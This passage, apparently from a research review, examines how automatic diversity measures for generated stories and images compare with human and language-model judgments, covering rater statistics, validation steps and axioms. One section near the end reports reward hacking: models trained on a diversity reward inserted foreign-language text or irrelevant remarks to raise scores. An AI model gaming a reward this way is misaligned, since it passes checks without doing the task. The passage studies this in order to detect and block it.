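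If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the Vendi Score's lead could be due to chance. The result is still good evidence that embeddings can follow experts' judgments of ideas. It applies only to coherent, plausible, on-topic writing, because the students also checked every set for these qualities.

People sometimes decide for themselves which parts of a text to compare. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) had three people compare sets of texts that a model had generated at different temperatures. In two of the four settings, more of the texts began in the same way. The raters tended to ignore the identical openings and judge what followed, while the automatic measure counted the openings and agreed less well with the raters. Ignoring a shared opening is reasonable for someone who wants different plots, but such ratings won't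 help someone who is concerned that every story starts with the same phrase.

### Language models as judges

Because human ratings are expensive, some researchers ask a language model to rate diversity instead. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used GPT-4o to assess 12 automatic measures. The texts were mostly sets of four sentences that had to include certain words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second 87% of the time, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. So they had it score each set from 1 to 5, averaged five scores per set, and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than half a point.

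Five trained annotators then judged 70 pairs of well-written sets. On average, GPT-4o agreed with an annotator on 80.6% of the pairs. Agreement among the annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, two annotators agreed on a little over 72% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore seems to have agreed with the annotators at least as often as they agreed with one another.

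Zhang and colleagues also tested the measures on deliberately bad sentences, some of them nonsensical and others with their words shuffled. For sets based on GPT-4-turbo's sentences, the results were:

| Agreement with GPT-4o | Well-written sets | Bad sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 74% | 28% |
| A version of the Vendi Score with embeddings | 80% | 81% |

Self-BLEU's ranking was the opposite of the judge's on most of the bad sets. However, the researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, and the annotators had checked only well-written sets. The second column therefore shows how well each measure agrees with the researchers' rule, which people may not apply.

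Other evidence for language-model judges is weaker. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) introduces DQO, a training method that rewards both quality and diversity, and compares a judge with people on 18 prompts. The judge and the people rated how strongly they preferred the DQO model's responses to a baseline's for diversity. The paper calls the two sets of ratings highly correlated, but the 18 pairs of scores it lists have a correlation of only about 0.41. With so few prompts, the true value could be close to zero. People leaned towards DQO on 17 prompts and were evenly split on the other, so a judge that always chose DQO would have agreed with them on 17 of the 18, even if it could not tell how varied any set of responses was.

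*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that varies the instructions a model receives before each request. The method raised the average diversity score from the researchers' main judge, itself a model, from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5. Compared with a panel of other models, this judge was the most lenient about diversity and agreed least with the rest. A judge that is equally lenient towards every method can still rank them correctly, but its scores don't show how much diversity people would perceive. The researchers also warn that agreement among judges cannot replace checks against human ratings. Models with similar training could easily overlook the same differences.

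### When the texts are poor

Most of these studies kept quality out of the comparison. Tevet and Berant told raters to ignore it, the study of research proposals used only acceptable sets, and the study of commonsense sentences compared sets of similar quality. Quality varied widely in an October 2026 study, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three methods: DQO, DDPO (a variant of direct preference optimisation), and their own method, DivLM. For each of 30 prompts, three people read a set of five stories from each model and rated the set's quality and diversity from 1 to 5.

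| | DQO | DDPO | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, human rating | 4.01 | 1.79 | 4.02 |
| Diversity, human rating | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.87 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.135 | 0.236 | 0.226 |
| Score for variety of genre, tone, style and names | 0.380 | 0.638 | 0.705 |

The two automatic scores come from a larger test with ten stories for each of 100 prompts. DDPO scores slightly higher than DivLM on embedding distance, but people rated its stories far less diverse than DivLM's and only a little more diverse than DQO's. DDPO's stories were also very poor, and fewer than 2% passed an automatic check for a complete narrative.

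Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that the poor quality lowered the diversity ratings. They note that DivLM's lead over DDPO was 31% in the human ratings but only 10.5% in their own automatic score. These percentages are hard to compare because the human scale starts at 1 and the automatic one at 0. Shifting the human scale to start at 0 would raise the 31% lead to 47%. The human ratings show a large gap where embedding distance shows almost none, which is clearer evidence that people were judging something different from what embedding distance measures.

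### Rater error or a sign of what people value

Whether raters are wrong to give poorly written texts lower diversity ratings depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the researcher wants to know how much five stories differ, a rater is wrong to lower the rating for clumsy prose when the plots are all different. A developer who sees only the low diversity score cannot tell whether to work on the plots or the prose. Adding such a score to a separate quality score would also count quality twice.

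When the aim is to judge how useful a set of texts would be, quality should count. A teacher choosing from ten stories gains little from a second unreadable one, however different it is from the first. For this reason, NoveltyBench's utility score and the effective diversity measure of Shypula and colleagues both give poor outputs less weight. A low human rating of a varied but poor set could therefore be a better guide to useful diversity than a high embedding distance.

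A third possibility is that the raters were right about the differences. Unfinished stories have no endings to compare, so a set of them may show fewer differences in plot. Their embeddings could still spread out because of comments that were not part of the story, such as remarks addressed to the user. About 60% of DDPO's outputs contained such comments, and readers may have disregarded them just as other raters disregarded identical openings.

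The ratings of the three models cannot show whether quality biases people's judgments of diversity, because the models' stories differed in much more than quality. A controlled experiment could start with five well-written stories with different plots. Researchers would make one copy of the set with the same events but clumsy sentences, and another with every story cut off halfway. They would ask some raters how different the stories in each set are, and others which set they prefer. If raters judged the stories in the clumsy copy to be less different than the originals, quality would be biasing them. If they did so only for the shortened copy, the missing events would be a more likely explanation. If the clumsy copy was less preferred but its stories were rated just as different, raters would be separating diversity from quality.

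## Asking people how varied a set of images is

A rater can look over eight pictures of apples in a few seconds and form an impression of how much they differ, whereas reading ten stories takes minutes. The impression depends on which differences the rater looks for, so the wording of the question strongly affects the answer.

### Judging variety at a glance

Ensemble perception is the ability to judge a property of a whole group, such as its average size or colour, from a brief look. People can judge variety this way too. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, showed 21 people a ring of 24 coloured letters for 0.3 seconds. A cue told them which quarter to watch, because they would have to recall a letter from it. They then judged whether the colours in part of the ring had low or high diversity. They were right 74.4% of the time about the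 quarter they had watched and 66.3% about the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group scored 79.0% and 67.3%.

Attention therefore seems to help, although the questions about the rest of the ring also covered three times as many letters and always came in the second half of the session. Kimchi and Sabary (2025) tested whether people notice the average size or tilt of background shapes while concentrating on something else, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Ensemble perception requires attention*.

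People also tend to see too much variety. In *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*, Warden, Witt and colleagues (2025) showed people nine circles in quick succession that differed in size or in the shade of one colour. People overestimated how much the circles varied, especially when the circles were nearly alike. An earlier study of tilted lines found an average overestimate of 50%. If the same bias applies to generated pictures, a generator with almost identical outputs would look less repetitive than it is. However, circles are much simpler than photographs, and raters can usually look at generated pictures for as long as they like.

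These experiments varied one feature at a time, but generated pictures differ in many features at once, especially when they show people. The review *Feminist Social Vision* reports that people can perceive how much race, gender and dominance vary in a group of faces. A rater asked only about "diversity" must decide which of these to judge.

### Why the question should name an attribute

Albuquerque and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed a template for asking raters about one attribute at a time. Raters see two sets of images side by side and choose one of four answers: the left set is more diverse, the right set is more diverse, the two are equally diverse, or they are unable to answer.

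The researchers first tried several versions of the question on a golden set, a collection of examples whose right answers they had fixed in advance. It covered ten concepts, each with one attribute, such as the colour of flowers. For flowers, the generator Imagen 3 drew roses in eight colours, eight kinds of red flower, and eight kinds of flower in eight colours. Only colour was supposed to count:

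| Sets compared | Intended answer | Answer if every difference counts |
|---|---|---|
| Roses in eight colours, or eight kinds of red flower | Roses | Equally diverse |
| Eight kinds in eight colours, or eight kinds of red flower | Eight kinds in eight colours | Eight kinds in eight colours |
| Roses in eight colours, or eight kinds in eight colours | Equally diverse | Eight kinds in eight colours |

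(One sentence of the paper gives a different pair as equally diverse, but it contradicts the sentence before it.)

The share of answers that matched the intended one depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Sets of four | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, and raters count its values first | – | 77.9% |

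When the question named no attribute, raters did no better than someone guessing between the first three answers, but they may still have seen the differences. A rater with perfect perception who didn't know that only colour counts, and who gave the answers in the last column of the first table, would match the intended answer in one comparison out of three. That is close to the real scores if the three comparisons were equally common. The low scores are therefore at least as much a sign of an ambiguous question as of poor perception.

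Naming the attribute solved most of the problem for sets of four. With sets of eight, raters had to keep track of 16 pictures, and accuracy was still only 53.3%. Here the difficulty probably did lie in perception or memory, because accuracy rose to 77.9% when raters first wrote down how many different colours each set contained. Their final answers also correlated strongly with their counts (0.88).

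The intended answers were sometimes wrong because they came from the prompts, and the pictures did not always show what the prompts asked for. One set of chairs should have shown eight materials, but every rater counted only three or four kinds, and the researchers inspected the pictures and agreed that the chairs looked alike. A careful rater could also count fewer than eight container materials, because the eight include both porcelain and ceramic, and both metal and stainless steel.

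Researchers who propose ways of making images more varied often ask people a broader question. In *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), 32 participants compared pairs of outputs on "Diversity & Creativity" as a single criterion. They favoured the new method over CADS, which adds noise to the encoding of the prompt, in 83.6% of judgments on this criterion and 78.7% of judgments on quality and fit to the prompt. These results cannot show which features varied, or whether better pictures made the sets seem more diverse.

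A broad question can still show which measures match people's overall impressions. *It's Never Too Late* adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise one diversity measure or another in sets of four pictures. When people were asked to choose the more varied set, they favoured those adjusted with the Vendi Score over those adjusted with the average distance between DINOv2 embeddings. The paper notes that one very different picture can raise the average distance even if the other three are alike.

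### Comparing five generators

For their main study, Albuquerque and colleagues had a language model suggest pairs of an everyday concept and an attribute, such as a tree and its species or a chair and its style. They removed five pairs whose attribute was hard to categorise, which left 86. None involved people, so the study provides no evidence about how raters judge demographic diversity.

The five generators were Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL·E 3 and Flux 1.1. Each made 20 pictures per prompt, from which the researchers formed ten overlapping sets of eight. Raters compared every pair of generators side by side and counted the attribute's values before answering. Twenty raters gave 24,591 annotations, including those from the pilot. With the final template, each annotation took an average of 32 seconds. The full design would need 43,000 annotations, with ten comparisons per concept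 for every pair of generators and five raters per comparison, so the raters must have completed only part of it.

Agreement between raters was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Raters agreed less when they had no attribute to count. In the user study for *RA-ClipScore*, where people chose the set closer in diversity to reference photographs, overall agreement was 72.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Counting makes raters more consistent, but users may not care about the attribute being counted.

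To rank the generators, Albuquerque and colleagues took the most common answer for each comparison and combined the comparisons into one result per concept. They then tested whether one generator had won on more concepts than chance would explain. If none of the 86 concepts were tied, a generator would have to win at least 53 for significance at the 95% level. No generator was significantly more varied than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. The results were the same with 74 randomly chosen concepts, but some significant differences disappeared with fewer.

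Differences in how well the images matched their prompts probably do not explain the ranking. Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 both averaged 0.959 out of 1 on an automatic test of prompt matching, yet raters found Imagen 3 significantly more varied. The ranking is of limited use now because all five generators are out of date. The study did not compare any generator before and after alignment training.

### How often the Vendi Score agreed

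The researchers used the annotations to test the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set from their embeddings. For each comparison in which raters had found one set more diverse, they checked whether that set also had the higher score. It did about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement did not differ significantly between the encoders used to produce the embeddings.

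The Vendi Score's agreement with raters rose to about 80% when their counts for the two sets differed by more than four, as they did in about 24% of the data. If that share also applies to the comparisons in this test, the score agreed with raters on only about 60% of those where the counts differed by four or fewer.

Both figures exclude comparisons that raters judged equal, but a developer also needs to know when two generators are about equally varied. Two sets will almost never have exactly the same Vendi Score, so a useful score should at least differ less between sets that people consider equal. One way to test this is to take a comparison that raters called equal and one that they did not, and check which has the smaller difference in score. With every encoder, the equal comparison had the smaller difference less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

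Some of the disagreement may come from the counting method, which measures only variety. The Vendi Score also depends on balance, so the two can rank sets differently even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, take two sets of eight apples:

| Apples | Colours counted | Effective number of colours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 1 green, 1 yellow, 1 brown | 4 | 2.93 |
| 3 red, 3 green, 2 yellow | 3 | 2.95 |

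A rater who follows the counts would call the first set more diverse, while the effective number is slightly higher for the second.

The Vendi Score did better at ranking generators than at comparing a single pair of image sets. In the paper's main comparison of three kinds of embedding, it never reversed a significant result from the raters. It did show some differences that the raters' results had not, such as a significant lead for Imagen 3 over Flux 1.1 with Inception embeddings. A score that is often wrong about one pair of sets can still rank generators reasonably well because some of its errors cancel out over many concepts.

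### Telling an encoder what to compare

Naming the attribute helped people a great deal, and Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether it also helped encoders that take both text and a picture. They compared questions about the attribute, such as the colour of the apple, with an irrelevant question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The relevant questions gave no consistent advantage, which suggests that the embeddings depended mostly on the picture and little on the text.

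Later work suggests that this was a weakness of those encoders rather than of the approach. TPIPS, which Wang and colleagues trained on about 940,000 human judgments, does respond to the name of a feature and came close to human agreement on new pictures of the same kind. It fell 10 points short of human agreement on the outputs of 17 image-editing and other graphics systems not used in its training. Raters could also answer "can't tell", which avoided forcing them to judge a difference they couldn't see. The researchers dropped a feature from a comparison when at least three of five raters gave that answer.

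Albuquerque and colleagues also gave the golden set to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can compare pictures directly, and told it to count the attribute's values. It matched the intended answers more often than the human raters did. The few mismatches concerned architectural styles, which some raters may not have known well. However, the golden set contrasts eight values with one, so its differences are much clearer than those between real generators. On the subtler differences in Wang and colleagues' test, even the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of human agreement.

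### Letting users say what should vary

In the study of five generators, a language model chose the attributes, but Khanuja and colleagues let users choose them in their tests of T-DIG. They recruited 58 people online, who each typed prompts, looked at a generator's default pictures, and described what they wanted to vary. This produced 405 pairs of a prompt and a request.

Many requests specified more than which attribute to vary. One person wanted pictures of people on a rollercoaster, with everyone in a picture sharing the same feeling but the feeling ranging from joy to terror across the pictures. If every picture mixed joyful and terrified faces, the set would contain plenty of different expressions but fail the request. Another person asked for several kinds of extreme weather, all at the same time of day. A third wanted a chef's race and gender to vary a lot and the outfit only a little,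 but the tool didn't let users set the amounts separately.

The participants' complaints also show that a set can vary without giving people what they want. One person who had asked for different styles of yukata, a light kimono, received nearly the same style in several colours. Another found that a woman's hair colour had changed, although the prompt had specified it. A description of the variation people want therefore has to include what must stay fixed and how large the differences should be.

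The requests also depend on what people had already seen. Someone whose first pictures showed four breeds of dog would have little reason to ask for different breeds. The 405 requests are therefore best read as a record of what people found missing from the default pictures of four particular generators.

A separate group of raters then compared sets of four pictures. They saw the prompt and the request, and scored each set from 1 to 10 for how much it varied in the requested way and for how well it fitted the prompt. They could also mark a request as not being about variation, and the researchers dropped it if most raters did so. The average scores for variation, across the four generators, were:

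| Method | Received the request? | Score for requested variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | No | 2.4–3.9 |
| Choosing 4 varied pictures out of 128 | No | 3.2–5.1 |
| CADS | No | 3.9–5.1 |
| T-DIG before training | Yes | 5.6–6.9 |
| T-DIG after training | Yes | 7.4–8.3 |

CADS scored low even though its DINOv2 embeddings were almost as spread out as T-DIG's. Much of that spread was evidently in features the users had not asked to vary.

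The scores probably exaggerate the gaps. The trained version of T-DIG appeared on every screen beside one other method, so raters may have marked the other method down by contrast. T-DIG also had the advantage of receiving the request. The version before training is a fairer comparison, because it uses an ordinary language model to rewrite the prompt to follow the same request. Raters found the trained version's pictures both more varied than this version's and at least as good a fit to the prompt in 48% to 58% of comparisons. Ties and split votes account for some of the rest.

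These raters judged how well a set of images followed someone else's request. The 58 users also rated their own results. They gave T-DIG an average of 3.95 out of 5 for diversity, and 89% found asking for variations more useful than accepting the default pictures.

### Choosing a set to use

People who need a picture may not choose the most varied set. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) asked raters to imagine that they and their coworkers needed an image for a presentation, and that two designers had each sketched eight possibilities. The raters chose which designer's sketches they would prefer to show the group. The sketches were actually sets of pictures from three image generators. With 1,500 prompts, three pairs of generators and three raters per comparison, the study collected 13,500 judgments.

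Raters agreed moderately when the prompts described existing photographs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 for short captions and 0.58 for long descriptions. Agreement fell to 0.33 for prompts that real users had written. These prompts often concerned style or mood.

The researchers then tested whether automatic measures could predict the choices on which all three raters agreed. A measure based only on the average similarity between the pictures in a set matched these choices in 42% to 53% of cases and showed no significant agreement with the raters. Measures that included relevance did better. Arabzadeh and colleagues estimated a picture's relevance from its similarity to an example known to suit the prompt. One of their measures adds up the value of the pictures in the order in which a person might look at them:

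value = Σ 0.9ⁱ⁻¹ × relevance of picture i × (1 − its similarity to the most similar earlier picture).

The factor 0.9 reflects the chance that the person goes on to the next picture, and the last factor is higher for pictures that are less similar to earlier ones. Suppose three pictures each have a relevance of 0.8. The second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has a maximum similarity of 0.3 to the first two. The near-copy contributes only 0.07, compared with 0.80 for the first picture and 0.45 for the third.

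Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that including novelty improves agreement with people, but their results are mixed. For one pair of generators, the measure matched the raters' choices as follows:

| Prompts | Relevance only | Relevance and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 55.3% | 61.2% |
| Long descriptions | 64.1% | 58.8% |
| Users' own prompts | 60.2% | 60.7% |

Novelty increased agreement for short captions, made almost no difference for users' prompts and reduced agreement for long descriptions. This may be because a long description leaves fewer details open, so people care more about whether each picture fits it. The scenario may also have favoured relevance, because the imaginary group had already agreed on a description of the image it wanted. A designer who was still looking for an idea might have valued variety more.

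## Testing a measure against human judgments

A measure that agrees with people about story endings may fail on photographs of chairs, so researchers have to test it for the purpose they have in mind. Suppose the purpose is to find out whether alignment training made a model's stories less varied in plot. The test could follow seven steps:

1. State the attribute (here, plot), the kind of output and the comparison that the measure should support.
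2. Build controlled sets in which only that attribute changes.
3. Build sets in which only irrelevant features change.
4. Collect human ratings of real outputs.
5. Hold out some models and prompts until every choice about the measure is final.
6. Compare the measure's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with one another.
7. Ask people which set they would rather receive.

### Controlled sets

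For step 2, a writer could prepare sets of ten stories with one, two, five and ten plots, while keeping names, length and quality the same. The score should rise with the number of plots. For step 3, the writer could keep five plots and change the names, swap synonyms or shuffle the words. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of commonsense sentences, argue that a reliable measure must not reward shuffled or nonsensical text. Changing the plots should also move the score more than changing the names, as when checking an encoder.

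Researchers may also overlook differences in how many exact copies each set contains. *PLDiv* (2026) compared several measures with human ratings of ten-response sets generated at different temperatures. Exact copies occurred in 58.1% of the story sets, and the ratings of the story sets closely followed the number of unique responses. A program that only counted copies could have matched these ratings well without detecting any other difference in meaning. Researchers can prevent this by giving every set the same number of copies, or none.

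Controlled sets also help readers interpret a score. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models' answers converge. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that study using pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but much less than the first baseline had suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues used a clustering program and a language model to identify different ideas, so this baseline also needs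 checking by people.

### Real outputs and held-out data

A measure that passes on controlled sets can still fail on real outputs, which differ in many ways at once. Su and colleagues note that their benchmark tests only whether measures rank datasets correctly, and that future work could examine whether people notice the differences in score. Raters should therefore judge sets from the kinds of model the researcher plans to compare. Some sets should be close in diversity, and raters should be able to answer "equally diverse".

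Researchers choose an encoder, a formula and perhaps a threshold, and each choice can fit the human ratings by luck. They should make these choices using one group of models and prompts, then test the finished measure once on a different group. Splitting the comparisons at random is a weaker safeguard because the same models and prompts would appear in both parts.

### Three statistics and how they fail

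Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same rating. Suppose two raters label 100 sets "varied" or "repetitive" and agree on 90 of them:

| | Both "varied" | Both "repetitive" | Disagree | Alpha |
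|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sets | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Mostly varied sets | 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 |

(The 10 disagreements split evenly in both rows.) The raters agree equally often in both rows, but chance alone would produce far more agreement in the second. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two raters, of about 0.05 for ratings of invented personas, although both annotators gave high ratings throughout. Researchers should report plain agreement alongside alpha and include sets from the whole range of diversity.

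Rank correlation compares two orderings. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, Spearman's version without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

It can be positive even if the measure is always wrong about sets for the same prompt. In this invented example, prompt A leaves less room for variation than prompt B:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
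| Rank from people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank from the measure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The sum of d² is 16, so ρ is 0.54, yet the measure reverses the order within each prompt. Researchers should therefore calculate the correlation within prompts as well. A similar gap appears between whole systems and single outputs. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), the translation score BLEU had a correlation above 0.9 with human judgments of whole systems translating into English, but below 0.5 for single sentences. (These are ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.)

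Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the measure and the raters choose the same set as more diverse. It is easy to understand, but people often leave out ties when they calculate it. The result also depends on which comparisons the test includes, and a high average can hide poor accuracy on the ones that matter most.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare 200 pairs of story sets and call 60 of the pairs equally diverse. The measure agrees with them on 98 of the other 140. The pairs are of two kinds:

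| Sets compared | Pairs without a tie | Measure agrees | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 98 | 70% | 62–78% |
| From unrelated models | 80 | 65 | 81% | 73–90% |
| From a base model and its aligned version | 60 | 33 | 55% | 42–68% |

The standard error for all 140 pairs is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 140), or 0.039. This formula assumes the comparisons are independent, so the interval should be wider if several pairs share a prompt.

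The measure does no better than guessing, within the margin of error, when comparing base models with their aligned versions, even though its overall figure is 70%. This makes it unsuitable for studying alignment training, but it may still be useful for comparing unrelated models on similar prompts.

The figure of 55% could be due to a problem with the measure or with the question. To find out which, the researcher can check how often each rater agrees with the majority of the other raters. If this agreement is 80% for the base and aligned pairs, people can see differences that the measure misses. If it is also near 55%, the question may be unclear or the differences too small.

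The direction of the 27 errors matters too. If the measure favoured the base model in 22 of them, it would exaggerate the loss of diversity. This could easily happen if base models write more disordered text and the measure gives disordered text higher scores.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the small gains in automatic scores commonly reported for summarization systems may not reliably predict which system people would judge better.

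If the measure always picks a winner, it gets all 60 human ties wrong and agrees with people on only 98 of the 200 pairs, or 49%. *Ties Matter* (2023), which concerns measures of quality, treats a tie as a third possible answer. For diversity, the researcher could count two scores as tied when they differ by less than a set margin. Suppose this produces 70 ties, of which 36 are also human ties, and the measure picks the right winner in 82 other pairs. Its accuracy rises to 118 of 200 pairs, or 59%. It finds 36 of the 60 human ties, but 34 of its 70 ties are wrong. The researcher must choose the margin on other data before the final test.

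### Why agreement among measures is not enough

Automatic measures can agree because they share a mistake. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) reports that, on single sentences, quality measures correlated at least 0.78 with one another but mostly 0.49 to 0.59 with human ratings.

Chen and colleagues compared diversity measures on 5,809 sets of ten responses, drawn from three models, four collections of prompts and five sampling methods. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. One measure, based on words, was the share of a response's words that were not part of a run of 5 to 12 words also found in the other nine responses. This measure was already close to its maximum for sets rated 2 or 3, whereas the average distance between embeddings rose through all five levels.

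The word-based measure reaches its maximum once responses no longer share runs of five words, however different their ideas become after that. Two methods could both score near the maximum and still differ greatly in how varied their ideas are.

The correlations between sets for the same prompt were:

| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance and word-based measure | 0.61 |
| Embedding distance and judge | 0.57 |
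| Word-based measure and judge | 0.43 |
| Embedding distances from different encoders | 0.85–0.94 |

Each of the three encoders had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the judge, so the last row is weaker support than it might seem to a researcher who tried all three. Random error does not explain the gaps. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into random halves and averaged the scores for each combination of model, prompt collection and method, each measure's two sets of averages had a correlation of about 0.97. A measure can therefore be very consistent without measuring what people mean by diversity.

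The judge is a language model, so its ratings cannot show which measure better matches human judgment. Five language-model judges that rated 95 of the sets agreed only weakly about diversity, with an alpha of 0.39. People would have to rate sets from each of the five levels to show whether the continued rise in embedding distance corresponds to differences they notice.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap when they reworded requests for metaphors. They used effective rank, which resembles the Vendi Score and estimates how many directions the embeddings spread in. Asking the model to write as a poet raised the effective rank of the pooled responses from 43.7 to 120.2, and two other embedding measures mostly rose as well. The effective number of ideas, based on labels from a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The label count is also less reliable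 because the share of responses that the labeling model could not classify roughly doubled.

### What axioms can rule out

Some failures are visible in a formula before anyone collects ratings. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three axioms, or basic requirements, for comparing sets of the same size:

- **Monotonicity:** increasing any distance between items, without reducing another, must raise the score.
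- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item unlike any other in the set must raise the score.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in the distances must not make the score jump.

Mean pairwise distance fails the second requirement. Imagine four stories on a scale from 0 for grim to 1 for cheerful, with the distance between two stories equal to the difference in their positions:

| Positions | Six pairwise distances | Mean |
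|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1/3, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.61 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.56 |

In each row, a new story replaces one duplicate, and the mean distance falls. A developer who used this measure as a training target could end up with copies of two extreme stories.

None of the 14 existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined meets all three requirements. Four of them are:

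| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Chamfer Distance | No | No | Yes |
| Share of unique items | No | Yes | No |

The share of unique items fails continuity because adding one comma to a copy turns it into a new item. In the paper's example for the Vendi Score, three arrows lie in a plane, with angles of 0.6 and 1.4 radians between neighbours. Moving the third arrow another 0.1 radians away from the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916 because, with cosine similarity, the score treats an arrow and its exact opposite as the same. The example requires a negative similarity, which is probably uncommon among answers to one prompt.

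Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that meet all three requirements. One multiplies together all the distances within each subset, takes the largest product for each subset size, and adds up these products. A subset with a duplicate has a product of zero, so the stories at 0, 0, 1, 1 score only 1, and the evenly spaced ones score 1.24. Both measures take too long to calculate for large sets, but ten outputs have only 1,013 subsets of two or more.

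The axioms rest on intuition. A rater might reasonably find two grim and two cheerful stories more diverse than four that range gradually from grim to cheerful. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) found that measures meeting its first four axioms could still give counter-intuitive results, and added a fifth. Even a measure that meets every axiom will miss differences in plot if its encoder ignores plot.

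### New ratings after training

A measure that agreed with human judgments can stop working once developers train a model to score higher on it. Suppose a score is the sum of perceived diversity and an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. If someone selects sets of outputs for their high scores, on average half of the amount by which those scores exceed the mean will be error. Training can also produce kinds of output that the original raters never saw.

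Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) documented such a case in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, while developing the DARLING method. They trained an already aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards. One multiplied a quality score by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other response to the same prompt. Another, DARLING, replaced the word-sequence measure with a classifier that detected responses with equivalent meanings.

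| Model | Distinct four-word sequences | Different meanings on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 93.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward alone | 94.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × four-word sequences | 95.6% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 96.0% | 5.49 |

Rewarding unusual word sequences preserved more meanings than rewarding quality alone. But a developer who looked only at the word measure would conclude that the model had become more varied, even though the number of meanings had fallen by about a third. On mathematics problems, the same kind of reward led models to insert text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was.

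The second column comes from a classifier, so the table doesn't show what people would perceive. DARLING's result needs particular care because the classifier in its reward was trained on the same human labels as the one in NoveltyBench.

Developers can block some of these shortcuts. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that models can exploit a reward for diversity alone by giving irrelevant, malformed, wordy or superficially different responses. The paper's method rewards diversity only above a quality threshold and penalizes known tricks. *GARDO* (2025) applies a similar rule to images, so that a generator gains nothing from strange but poor pictures. Even with these safeguards, high-quality responses can differ only in ways that users do not care about, so after training, researchers should have people compare the new outputs with the old ones and check the measure's accuracy again.

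### From perceived to preferred sets

Asking people which set is more varied tests only how they perceive diversity. To learn whether they want that diversity, a researcher should describe the task and ask, "Which set would you rather receive?", with "no preference" as an option. Different people should answer the two questions so that one answer does not influence the other.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) comes close to this test. Sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative work saw outputs from four systems and chose one or more that they would most want to use. Half chose the system that departed most from models' usual answers, and only one person chose ordinary sampling. The study is small, and the researchers had explained their method for detecting common answers before asking participants to choose. Participants also saw only one output per system for each task, so the study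 did not test whether they would prefer a more varied set.

An average preference can hide disagreement. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) found that some pairs of generated interfaces split users almost evenly, while others drew nearly unanimous choices. The split may also follow groups of users. Suppose 50 novelists and 50 teachers choose between a varied set of stories and a more uniform one:

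| Raters | Prefer the varied set |
|---|---|
| Novelists | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Teachers | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Everyone | 55 of 100 (55%) |

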